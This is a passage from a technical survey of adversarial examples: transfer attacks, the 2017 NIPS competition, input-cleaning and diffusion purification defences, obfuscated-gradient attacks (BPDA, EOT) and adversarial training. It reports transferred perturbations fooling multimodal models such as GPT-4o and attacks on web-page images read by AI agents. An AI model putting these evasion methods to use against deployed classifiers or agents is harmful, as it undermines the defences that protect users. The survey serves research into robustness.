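Against undefended models, the best transferred attacks at this budget are now nearly as effective as white-box ones, even across very different architectures. The figures for the adversarially trained model overstate the attacks' effect, because the benchmark counts every misclassified image as a success, including images the model would have got wrong anyway. Even the weakest attacks score 38–40% against this model, so most of that is probably ordinary error. If so, momentum achieved almost nothing against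 it, and DRA added about 30 points.

### Robust models as sources

Nearly all these results come from undefended source models. Na's group noticed in 2017 that multi-step perturbations transferred better between adversarially trained networks, and two recent studies tested this on a large scale.

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) collected 98 undefended and 92 defended models, though most of the defended ones were for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they ran nine attacks against 68 undefended and 17 defended models at ε = 4. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 architectures at ε = 2. They then computed perturbations at ε = 16 on standard and adversarially trained versions of four small architectures, and tested them on both versions of eight larger ones. The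 table compares average error rates. For the first study, it uses the defended source model of median robustness.

| Source model | Attacked model | Fenaux and colleagues, ε = 4 | Awad and colleagues, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| Defended | Undefended | 32.4% | 73.4% |
| Undefended | Defended | 30.0% | 51.9% |
| Defended | Defended | 32.6% | 86.8% |

Both studies found that attacks made on a defended source work better against a defended model. They disagree about undefended models, where defended sources did much worse in the first study and somewhat better in the second. The difference in attack budgets probably explains much of this disagreement. An attack at ε = 4 may fail to fool a defended source, which leaves little to transfer. Awad's sources were trained at ε = 2, and an attack at ε = 16 easily fools them.

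Awad and colleagues suggest that robust models share features that correspond to visible parts of objects, so disrupting them causes errors in many models at once. In their example, an adversarially trained DenseNet relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the standard version relied on feather texture and background. This is consistent with Klabunde's finding that robust models use more similar features, but a single image can't show that the explanation holds generally.

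The practical danger of transferred attacks depends heavily on the perturbation budget. Fenaux and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations severely underestimated transfer to defended models because they used only undefended source models. They are right in relative terms, since using a defended source roughly doubled the damage done by the best attack on ImageNet. But the defended models already misclassified an average of 28.3% of unaltered images, and no attack raised that average above 36.5%. Adversarial training therefore still stops most transferred attacks at ε = 4. Hiding whether a model is defended helps very little, because the defender lost at most 0.64 points on ImageNet by disclosing it in their game-theoretic analysis.

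On CIFAR-10, Fenaux and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a defended source's robustness and how well its perturbations transferred. Techniques developed on undefended sources may not work on defended ones. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that diverse inputs reduce transfer when the source is robust, mostly because of the resizing.

### Problems with the comparisons

Reported success rates are hard to compare across papers, even for the same attack. The diverse inputs attack, transferred from a ResNet-50 to Inception v3 at ε = 16, succeeded on 76.1% of images in Liang's tests and 57.1% in Wang's. Both ran the attack for ten steps on an image set from the same 2017 competition, but they used different step sizes and image resolutions, and perhaps different model parameters.

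Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks fail to beat older ones under equal conditions. Variance tuning, an early refinement of momentum that also uses gradients from nearby points, averaged 52.7%, against 36.3% and 39.9% for two later gradient-based methods. This can go unnoticed when a paper leaves out the strongest earlier attack of the same kind, or compares an input-varying attack only with gradient-based ones. Some papers also test images stored with fractional pixel values, although an attacker would normally have to save the image with whole-number values.

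Unequal computation also makes a ranking by success rate alone misleading. Momentum needs ten gradients per image, whereas OPS, as Liang and colleagues ran it, needs 2,000, because it uses 200 altered copies at each of ten steps. OPS took 6.3 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with about 0.7 for Liang and colleagues' own attack. An attacker with one important picture could accept the longer time.

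The attacked models are often old. Liang's 2026 paper includes the three ensemble-trained models from 2017 among its defences, and the strongest version of its attack fooled them with 39.4–65.3% of the adversarial images made using a ResNet-50. White-box attacks had broken that kind of training by 2018, so fooling these models is now little evidence of how an attack would do against current defences.

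Finally, ε = 16 is a large budget for an attack. RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models, uses 4 for ImageNet. Dong and colleagues found that transfer grew roughly in proportion to the budget, so most published rates would be much lower at 4. Even at 4, though, the strongest attack in Fenaux's tests, Admix, which mixes in parts of other photographs, raised the average error of undefended models from 24.2% to 71.1%.

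### From classifiers to multimodal models

Researchers also report that perturbations computed on image classifiers can mislead multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures. Liang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2-VL on 100 altered images. Under the paper's main attack, the models failed to name the main object in 58–76% of cases.

Those figures probably overstate the effect. The paper gives no failure rate for the unaltered pictures, and it may count a model as fooled for answering "dog" when ImageNet's label is a particular breed. At least part of the effect is real, because attacks of different strength produced different failure rates on the same images. All three models date from 2024, so the result may not hold for their successors.

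## The 2017 NIPS competition and defences that clean or randomise the input

Researchers who test their own defences can easily choose attacks that are too weak. In 2017 Kurakin and colleagues organised a competition at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, in which independent teams attacked each other's defences. The top two defences both altered the image before classifying it, and both scored above 92% on average. Within a year, white-box attacks had reduced the accuracy of both underlying methods to zero.

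### The rules

The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret images, all new photographs of things in ImageNet's classes. They labelled the photographs with a pretrained classifier and checked the labels by hand. This probably favoured pictures that are easy to classify, so the contest's accuracies are not comparable with those on ImageNet's validation images.

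For each batch of 100 images, the organisers' software randomly chose a perturbation budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 and clipped any change that exceeded it. Each entry had 500 seconds to process a batch. Attackers could neither inspect nor query the defences, so they had to rely on transfer from other models.

### Average and worst-case scores

A defence earned one point for each altered image that it classified correctly. Its score was the average over all attacks and images:

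average = (1 / |A|N) Σ_a Σ_k [d(a(I_k)) = y_k].

A is the set of attacks, N is the number of images, and d(a(I_k)) is the defence's prediction for image k after attack a. The square bracket equals 1 if the prediction matches the true label y_k and 0 otherwise. After the contest, the organisers also computed each defence's accuracy against the single attack that did it the most damage:

worst case = (1 / N) min_a Σ_k [d(a(I_k)) = y_k].

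| Rank | Team | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organisers' baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning defence did well on average but misclassified about 4,400 of the 5,000 images from one attack. The organisers excluded entries that crashed or ran out of time, and the published totals imply that 145 attacks counted towards the scores. The winning defence therefore faced 725,000 altered images, of which it misclassified about 34,000. The entry ranked 24th had the best worst-case score, 53.6%.

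Many of the attacks were weak, which raised the averages. The organisers' FGSM baseline came 44th among the untargeted attacks, so about half of those entries did worse than a method from 2014. The worst case is a better guide to security than the average, because a real attacker would not choose among these attacks at random. Even the worst case understates the threat, because it assumes the attacker uses one method for all 5,000 images. An attacker who could check the results would use whichever method worked on each image.

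The attacks' scores varied just as widely from one defence to another. The best untargeted attack, Dong's momentum method, fooled the defences on 78.2% of images on average, but fooled the most resistant defence on only 13.6%. The best targeted attack produced the chosen class 40.2% of the time, and every targeted attack failed completely against at least one defence.

The fourth-placed untargeted attack trained a network to produce the perturbation directly. It scored 76.9% and took 76 seconds per batch, compared with 423 for the winner. Its perturbations looked like jigsaw pieces and often led classifiers to predict "jigsaw puzzle", a label that many of Liu's transferred examples had also received.

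### What happened to the ensemble-trained model

Tramèr and colleagues entered an Inception ResNet v2 trained with Ensemble Adversarial Training in an early round, where it came first of 70 entries with 95.3%. They then released the model, and the organisers built a baseline on it that came 56th in the final round, with 77.3% on average and 1.9% at worst.

The release probably explains much of this fall, because it gave attackers white-box access to one of the defences they faced. The winning attack included the model among its eight source models, and the fourth-placed team fed the model's gradients into its attack network. The attacks also improved between rounds, so the effect of the release alone is uncertain.

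Related models that an attacker had not used also did badly. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, combined several source models with random tilts and stretches of the image. At ε = 16, Huang's attack fooled two held-out Inception v3 models trained with Ensemble Adversarial Training on 62.8% and 58.1% of images. No attack in the original tests had raised the error rate of such a model above 34%.

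### The winning denoiser

The winning team described its method in more detail in a separate paper. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained a network D to predict the perturbation, which they then subtracted from the image:

x̂ = X_adv − D(X_adv).

They first trained D to make the cleaned image x̂ match the original X pixel by pixel, with the loss ‖x̂ − X‖₁. At ε = 16 this removed more than half of the average pixel error, but Inception v3 still classified only 13.8% of the cleaned images correctly, compared with 14.4% without cleaning. The classifier's layers amplified the remaining error until, by the last layer, it was almost as large as the error from the uncleaned image.

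The remedy was to measure the error where it matters for classification. The guided denoiser minimises

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(X)‖₁,

where f_l is the output of a late layer l of a fixed classifier. The contest entry used the last convolutional layer, and another version used the logits. Training changes only the denoiser's parameters, and it needs no labels because the classifier's response to the original image serves as the target.

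With the logit version of the denoiser, Inception v3 classified 69.2% of images correctly at ε = 16 when the attack came from Inception v3 itself, and 72.2% when it came from Inception v4. An Inception v3 trained with Ensemble Adversarial Training reached 58.0% and 62.0% on the same images. The denoiser lowered clean accuracy by only 0.5 points, and Liao and colleagues built its training set from only 30,000 photographs. It also protected a ResNet that was not used in its training, raising accuracy from 38.4% to 71.7%.

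The cleaned images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones. The denoiser removed some of the perturbation and added a pattern of its own that pushed the classifier's features back towards their original values. For the contest, the team trained one denoiser for each of four classifiers and averaged the classifiers' logits.

### Random resizing and padding

The second-placed team changed the perturbation's position and scale rather than trying to remove it. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resize each 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels a side, then place it at a random position in a black 331 × 331 frame. An image resized to r pixels a side fits in (332 − r)² positions, which gives 12,528 patterns across all sizes. They expected this to disrupt multi-step perturbations in particular, and later used nearly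 the same transformation in the diverse inputs attack.

The table shows how often Inception v3 with this defence was correct, depending on how much of the defence the attacker took into account. The tests used only images that the undefended network classified correctly.

| Attack computed on | FGSM, ε = 10 | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| The undefended network | 52.4% | 96.9% |
| One fixed pattern | 51.8% | 97.4% |
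| 21 fixed patterns together | 32.8% | 62.9% |

The figures in the last column are high largely because Carlini and Wagner's attack makes minimal perturbations, which are easy to undo. In a separate test, enlarging the image by one pixel raised accuracy under this attack from 2.6% to 97.8%.

Attacking 21 patterns at once was far more effective, but Xie and colleagues did not try more patterns because they considered an attack on all 12,528 "computationally impossible". For the contest, they added the random layers to Tramèr's released model and averaged its predictions over 30 patterns. This raised the score from the baseline's 77.3% to 92.4%.

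The fourth-placed entry was simpler still. It applied a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the median of a small neighbourhood, and averaged the predictions of several adversarially trained models. In the team's own tests, attacks computed directly on four such models fooled the group on every image without the filter and on 39% of images with it. The attacks were computed without accounting for the filter, however, and filtering barely helped an ordinary Inception v4.

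### Five input transformations

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five ways to clean an ImageNet photograph. Two rebuild the picture, and the other three are standard: averaging predictions over 30 random crops, reducing each colour value to 3 bits, and JPEG compression.

Total variation minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and looks for the smoothest image z that agrees with them:

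minimise ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z).

The mask M is 1 for the pixels it keeps and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the total variation TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A faint, noisy perturbation has a high total variation, so the smoothest image tends to leave it out. Image quilting replaces every small patch with a similar one from a database of a million patches cut from clean photographs, so the result contains no pixels that the attacker has altered.

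Retraining the classifier on transformed images made all five defences much more effective. The best combination, which used cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting with an Inception v4, kept 70–72% accuracy against four attacks transferred from a ResNet-50, compared with 75% on clean images. Cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting kept 31–50% accuracy when the attacker had access to the retrained ResNet-50 but ignored the transformation.

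Guo and colleagues compared these results with Tramèr's model, which kept only 5.1% accuracy under a multi-step attack. They acknowledged that the comparison favours the transformations, because the attacker knew all of Tramèr's defence but only part of theirs. They concluded that a strong transformation should be random and impossible to differentiate, so that an attacker cannot compute a useful gradient through it.

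### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

About three months later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) overturned that conclusion in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They call this effect obfuscated gradients. It follows from the defence's design, whereas the gradient masking that Tramèr's group found is learned in training. They distinguish three causes and give a different way for an attacker to get around each.

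**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because some step of the defence has no useful derivative. Reducing a colour value to 3 bits, for example, leaves eight levels about 36 steps apart. A tiny change in the input usually leaves the output as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The remedy, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real defence g when computing the prediction but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. A cleaning step returns an image close to its input, so the simplest approximation treats g as if it did nothing:

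∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(x′), evaluated at x′ = g(x).

Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. Xu's group later used the same approximation to attack through a printer and camera.

**Stochastic gradients** come from randomised defences. A gradient computed for one random pattern may not work for the next, so the attacker averages gradients over several random draws at each step, as in expectation over transformation (EOT). This also answers the objection about 12,528 patterns, because the attack never needs to process them all at once, just as training a network doesn't require the whole dataset at every step.

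**Vanishing and exploding gradients** can arise when a defence g repeats a computation many times, for example to search for the closest "natural" image. Backpropagating through all the repetitions can make the gradient close to zero or extremely large. To avoid this, the attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the defence leaves unchanged (g(h(z)) = h(z)). The attacker can then search over z without differentiating through g.

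Athalye and colleagues also list signs of obfuscated gradients, one of which is that a one-step attack beats a multi-step one. This had already happened in Xie's results, where accuracy was 32.8% under the one-step FGSM attack and 62.9% under the much stronger, multi-step Carlini and Wagner attack.

### The ImageNet defences under white-box attack

The guided denoiser, the contest's winning method, is an ordinary network without obfuscated gradients, so an attacker can differentiate through the denoiser and the classifier together. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, did this with unmodified PGD. At ε = 4, the defended model classified no image correctly, and the attack produced the attacker's chosen class every time.

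The table compares the defenders' own results with accuracy under adaptive attacks, which use full knowledge of the defence.

| Defence | Defenders' own test | Adaptive attack | Size of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | ε = 8 |
| Strongest input transformation | over 60% | 0% | smallest L2 size that Guo tested |
| Guided denoiser | 74–76% | 0% | ε = 4 |

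The randomised defence failed even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong all ten times. They also used a smaller budget than the FGSM attack behind the 32.8%. Against total variation minimisation and quilting, which are random and non-differentiable, they combined BPDA with EOT. Athalye and Carlini also used BPDA against Pixel Deflection, which randomly swaps nearby pixels and then smooths the image, and reduced its accuracy to 0% at ε = 4.

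These experiments attacked the published methods, not the full contest entries, which combined several classifiers or averaged many random patterns. Averaging alone probably would not have protected the entries, because EOT optimises against the average prediction.

Simple cleaning still fails in the same way in new settings. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested it on pictures of web-shop pages that AI agents read. On 60 pages, accuracy with JPEG compression was 40.0% under an attack that ignored the compression and 8.3% under one that accounted for it.

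### The case for a black-box standard

Before these attacks appeared, Liao and colleagues had argued that white-box attacks are less likely in practical systems, so defences against black-box attacks are more desirable. They also noted that the attacks they called "white-box" came from an attacker unaware of the denoiser. The contest tested defences under black-box conditions, so a 0% white-box accuracy doesn't contradict a 95.3% black-box score. Kurakin and colleagues accepted that denoising fails against an attacker who knows about it, but considered it effective in practice against black-box attacks.

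Athalye and Carlini object that an attacker who has not considered that there might be a defence is too weak to be interesting. Even in a black-box setting, the attacker may know the type of defence but not its parameters. Such an attacker could train their own denoiser and attack through it, which the contest's teams had no particular reason to do. Athalye and Carlini add that, in their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box attacks too.

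The contest's results support the objection. One black-box entry fooled the winning defence on 88% of images without access to it, so the 95.3% reflects performance against a typical entrant, not a capable attacker. The case is somewhat stronger for quilting. Its designers told Athalye's group that it might hold up better if the attacker did not know the exact quilting process, but none of these studies tested that.

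### Purification by diffusion models

The idea of cleaning the input returned with better generative models. A diffusion model learns to undo noise that its training procedure adds to photographs in many small steps:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · z.

Here z is fresh Gaussian noise and β_t sets the size of step t. In 2022 Weili Nie and colleagues used such a model in a defence called DiffPure. It adds noise to the incoming image for a limited number of steps, which masks the perturbation. The model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Neither the classifier nor the diffusion model has to be trained on adversarial examples.

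The noise must be strong enough to remove the perturbation but weak enough to preserve the object. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) reports results for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at ε = 4. Raising the noise level from 0.2 to 0.3 increased robust accuracy from 40.6% to 48.2% and lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point. At 0.4, robust accuracy fell to 41.7% and clean accuracy to 61.7%.

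Diffusion purification is random and very deep, which makes it hard to attack and therefore hard to test. Exact backpropagation normally stores every intermediate step, which takes more memory than a graphics card has. Nie's group instead used the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient by solving a second equation backwards and needs little memory.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, showed that DiffPure's measured robustness depends heavily on how the attack computes gradients. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 74.4% accuracy under an attack that used the adjoint method, but 46.8% when they backpropagated directly through a shortened version of the purifier. On ImageNet at ε = 4, DiffPure kept 38.7%, and their own purifier, which cleans the image several times with increasing noise, kept 42.2%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 39.1%,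 so purification still looked competitive.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, removed the need for a shortened version. Their attack saves only the image after each purification step. In the backward pass, it recomputes one step at a time, computes that step's exact gradient and passes it to the step before. This roughly doubles the computing time but keeps the graphics card's memory use constant. They used 50 attack steps on ImageNet at ε = 4 and averaged each gradient over 20 random purifications.

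| Classifier behind DiffPure | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, Nie's test | Robust accuracy, exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 40.9% | 22% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 81% | 44.4% | 34% |

The test used only 100 images, so sampling error gives a range of roughly 15% to 31% for the ResNet-50. The earlier figure of 40.9% is well above that range. For the WideResNet, the range reaches almost 44%, so the evidence of a fall is weaker. Unlike the defences of 2017, DiffPure still classifies some images correctly under a strong white-box attack, but with a ResNet-50 it now looks clearly worse than the adversarially trained network in Lee and Kim's comparison.

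Randomness can also make an attack look too strong. Some evaluations count an image as broken the first time a random purification leads to an error, even if most runs would give the right answer. Du and colleagues rechecked one such attack on CIFAR-10 by averaging 50 purifications per image and found that DiffPure's accuracy under it was 61.6%, not the published 46.9%.

The computation needed for a proper test remains a problem. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack that approximated a diffusion purifier's gradient with a separate network did no damage. A second attack, on a weaker purifier with only nine diffusion steps, cut accuracy from 70.7% to about 20%, but it took two high-end graphics cards two days to attack 64 images.

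Newer purifiers have been tested better than DiffPure was, though not always with the strongest tests available. The evaluation in *NADD* (2026) averages over 20 random samples but covers only 512 images because adaptive attacks are slow. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites evidence that PGD with such averaging is more effective than AutoAttack against diffusion defences, but uses AutoAttack with full gradients to make its results comparable with those for adversarial training.

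Adding purification to adversarial training doesn't necessarily improve robustness. When Lee and Kim placed a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, robust accuracy fell from 69.0% to 58.2% with moderate noise and to 53.0% with more noise.

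## Adversarial training on multi-step perturbations

Adversarial training on PGD examples remained effective after attacks had broken the defences that clean or randomise the input. Kannan and colleagues note that it was the only defence of its kind that Athalye and colleagues could not break, but until 2018 nobody had succeeded in using it on ImageNet. A longer attack broke the first defence reported to succeed there. By the end of 2018, another group had trained an ImageNet classifier that kept over 40% accuracy after 2,000 attack steps.

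### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues use PGD to approach the min-max objective that one-step training approximates poorly:

minimise over θ: E[max J(θ, X + δ, y)], with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The attacker maximizes the loss over perturbations, and the defender minimizes that maximum over the network's parameters θ. If the resulting loss were close to zero, almost no attack within the budget would succeed. But PGD finds only a good local maximum, so a low loss on PGD examples doesn't guarantee this.

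Training alternates between the two problems, running PGD on each batch and then updating the parameters. The worst perturbation changes whenever the parameters do, so it isn't obvious that these updates lower the min-max objective. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem implies that a small update that lowers the loss at the worst perturbation also lowers the maximum loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because rectified linear units make the loss non-smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum. In practice, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily as Mądry's networks trained.

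Solving the inner problem with K steps of PGD makes training take about K + 1 times as much computation as usual, because each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. That is about eight times for Mądry's seven-step attack on CIFAR-10 and 31 times for a 30-step attack.

A robust classifier also needs a more complicated decision boundary. An ordinary classifier only has to put each image on the correct side of the boundary, but a robust one has to put the whole cube of allowed perturbations around the image on that side. A simple boundary that separates the images may cut through many of these cubes. Mądry gives this as the reason robust networks have to be larger.

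### The first run on ImageNet

Kannan and colleagues trained an Inception v3 on 53 machines with one P100 graphics card each. Fifty were active at any time, with three in reserve. Each update combined gradients from all fifty active machines, which processed 32 images each, for a batch of 1,600. Training took about six days. When the machines instead updated the parameters independently, some gradients were out of date and training converged poorly.

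The group made two changes to Mądry's method. They added the loss on clean images to the objective, to preserve clean accuracy:

minimise over θ: E[max J(θ, X + δ, y)] + E[J(θ, X, y)].

They also trained and tested with targeted attacks because, like Kurakin's group in 2016, they did not consider confusions between similar classes meaningful.

At ε = 16, the model trained on multi-step examples had 3.9% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack tested, compared with 1.5% for Kurakin's model, which was trained on one-step examples. The run showed that multi-step training could converge on ImageNet, but it produced almost no robustness.

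### Adversarial logit pairing

The same paper proposed a remedy. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to label both a photograph of a cat and its altered version "cat", but nothing in the loss indicates that the two are versions of the same picture. Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty for any difference between their logits:

J(θ) + (λ/m) Σᵢ L(f(Xᵢ), f(Xᵢ_adv)).

J(θ) is the usual loss on a batch of m clean images and their m altered versions, f gives the network's logits, L is the squared distance between two sets of logits, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a clean image of a cat gets a logit of 8 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and its altered version gets 5 and 4. The network labels both correctly, but the logits differ by 3 in each class, so the penalty still pushes the two sets of logits closer together.

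With pairing, the reported white-box accuracy rose from 3.9% to 27.9%, and a ResNet-101 reached 30.2%. Clean accuracy was about 72%. Kannan and colleagues called this the state of the art but warned that someone might develop attacks against it. Their own attacks used at most ten steps. Even with their largest step size, 2, ten steps can move a pixel value by at most 20, which leaves little room to reverse steps in the wrong direction when the budget is 16.

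### The refutation

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested an ImageNet model that Kannan's group had released. They first used the group's own test code and lowered accuracy substantially just by raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100. Under attacks of up to 1,000 steps, the model classified 0.6% of images correctly and gave the attacker's chosen class for 98.6%. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

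Engstrom and colleagues identified two ways in which logit pairing departs from Mądry's min-max objective. That objective counts the loss only at the perturbations the attacker chooses, whereas logit pairing also minimises the loss on clean images. It also trains on targeted examples, which lower the loss for some other class instead of raising the loss for the true one, so the network doesn't train on the most damaging perturbations. Kannan's group had cited Athalye's advice to use targeted attacks on ImageNet, but that advice was for people demonstrating an attack. Reaching a chosen class is harder for the attacker than causing any error, so an untargeted attack is the harder test for a defender.

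They also plotted the loss around individual test images. Near some of them, the paired model's loss was lower and bumpier than the undefended model's. PGD needed more steps to get past the bumps but still succeeded, so this was another case of gradient masking.

Kannan's group acknowledged the result in private correspondence and said that the published figures came from different, unreleased models, which they were investigating. The released model's training also differed from the paper's main recommendation. According to Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, it combined pairing with training on clean examples only, whereas Kannan's paper mainly recommends pairing with mixed batches. Strictly speaking, the 0.6% and the 27.9% therefore describe different models, which weakens the refutation.

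Xie and Yuille trained a ResNet-101 with the settings in Kannan's paper, and its accuracy was 38.1% under a ten-step attack and 2.1% under a 2,000-step attack. This result largely settled the question by showing that the recommended version also fails, at least when its training attack has only ten steps.

### What pairing adds

Mosbach and colleagues tested several versions on Tiny ImageNet, including another model that Kannan's group had released. The table gives accuracy under targeted attacks at ε = 16. The stronger attack takes 400 steps from each of 100 random starting points and keeps the most damaging result.

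| Training | Clean images | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released pairing model | 72.0% | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Mixed batches | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Mixed batches and pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Adversarial images only | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| Adversarial images only, and pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

The released model looks the most robust in the ten-step test but is the least robust in the stronger one. Its high clean accuracy probably comes from earlier training on the full ImageNet, which the other models did not have. Pairing added about four points when models were trained on mixed batches, but only 0.2 points when they were trained on adversarial images alone. That 0.2-point gain is within the sampling error of a 1,000-image test, and clean accuracy fell by four points. Mosbach and colleagues also found that training on untargeted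 examples gave better results than training on targeted ones, which supports the second part of Engstrom's diagnosis.

Kannan's group had also proposed logit squeezing, an alternative that takes less compute because it penalises large logits instead of training on adversarial examples. On MNIST, a model trained this way had 70.6% accuracy under Mosbach's default attack. An attack with larger steps, more steps and 10,000 random starts reduced its accuracy to 5.0%.

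Pairing has a similar effect on the logits. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, point out that scaling all the logits by a factor γ scales the pairing penalty by γ², so a network can reduce the penalty by shrinking its logits. On CIFAR-10, pairing cut the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02. Penalising large logits directly, without pairing, gave slightly more than half of pairing's improvement under a ten-step attack. Given what happened to logit squeezing, a ten-step test is weak evidence that this part of the gain is real. On small datasets, however, Summers and Dinneen report that pairing still helped against attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

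### Longer training attacks and no clean images

In late 2018, Xie, Wu and colleagues trained ImageNet models that withstood much longer attacks (*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*). They used only adversarial images for training, each computed with 30 PGD steps at ε = 16. Training ran on 128 V100 graphics cards with 32 images each, for a batch of 4,096. It took about 38 hours for a ResNet-101 and 52 hours for a ResNet-152.

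The paper's title refers to an addition to the network. Xie and colleagues noticed that a perturbation too faint to see in the image causes strong, scattered responses in the network's intermediate layers. To suppress them, they inserted blocks that replace the features xᵢ at each location with a weighted average over all locations:

yᵢ = Σⱼ w(xᵢ, xⱼ) xⱼ.

The weights add up to 1 and are largest for locations with similar features, so isolated noise tends to average out. The block passes the weighted average through a small convolution and adds the output to the original features, which keeps useful detail that the averaging would remove.

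Four such blocks raised the ResNet-152's accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7% under a ten-step targeted attack, and from 39.2% to 42.6% under 2,000 steps. Blocks with the same structure but no averaging helped less, so the gain didn't come only from extra parameters. Without adversarial training, the blocks made no significant difference to clean accuracy.

Most of the progress came from the training procedure. Even the smaller ResNet-101, without denoising blocks, had 49.7% accuracy against a ten-step attack, compared with 27.9% reported for logit pairing on Inception v3. Xie and Yuille later varied the procedure on a ResNet-152 while keeping everything else fixed. The columns on the right show accuracy under targeted PGD at ε = 16 with increasing numbers of steps.

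| Training images | Steps in training attack | Clean images | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 10 | 78.4% | 56.6% | 28.8% | 3.2% |
| Mixed, with pairing | 10 | 74.9% | 47.3% | 22.4% | 3.3% |
| Mixed | 30 | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 20.9% |
| Mixed, with pairing | 30 | 73.5% | 48.8% | 34.1% | 23.0% |
| Adversarial only | 10 | 66.0% | 53.6% | 41.1% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial only | 30 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |

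The model with the highest accuracy under a ten-step attack has the lowest under a 2,000-step attack. With pairing, lengthening the training attack from 10 to 30 steps raised accuracy under the 2,000-step attack by almost 20 points, while changes to the optimiser, learning rate and number of graphics cards made little difference. Removing clean images from training helped even more, which supports the first part of Engstrom's diagnosis. It also made the length of the training attack much less important. A network trained only on adversarial images kept 35.9% accuracy even with a five-step training attack, while the equivalent network trained on mixed batches kept none.

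Clean images did harm mainly because they shared normalisation statistics with adversarial images. However, mixed batches work with ordinary batch normalisation at ε = 8, perhaps because smaller perturbations change the statistics less.

Even when a network trains only on adversarial images, the normalisation averages collected during training do not quite match the values it computes on each batch. Xie and Yuille therefore used the fixed averages for the last ten epochs of training, as the network does at test time. This raised accuracy against a 2,000-step attack from 39.2% to 42.2%. Deeper networks trained this way did better still, with a ResNet-638 reaching 46.7%.

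Robustness at this perturbation budget comes with much lower clean accuracy. The ResNet-152 trained only on adversarial images classified 62.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 78.9% after ordinary training. Much of the loss seems to come from the normalisation layers, because retraining only those on clean images raised clean accuracy to 73%. When Xie and Yuille instead retrained only the normalisation layers of an ordinary network on adversarial images, its accuracy under attack was 0%, so the other layers have to be trained on adversarial images too.

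The adversarially trained networks also did well against black-box attacks. In the 2018 successor to the NIPS competition, a defence got credit for an image only if it correctly classified every attacker's version of it, at ε = 32. An entry based on feature denoising scored 50.6% against 48 attackers, and the runner-up scored 40.8%. Xie and colleagues also used this rule to test defences against the five best attacks from 2017. Liao's guided denoiser, the 2017 winner, scored 0.04%, and the adversarially trained ResNet-152 without denoising blocks scored 43.1%.

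### Free and fast adversarial training

Few laboratories had the computing power for these runs. Kannan's took about 7,200 GPU-hours, and Xie's ResNet-152 took about 6,700 on faster GPUs. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a robust ResNet-50 in under 50 hours on four P100 GPUs, or less than 200 GPU-hours.

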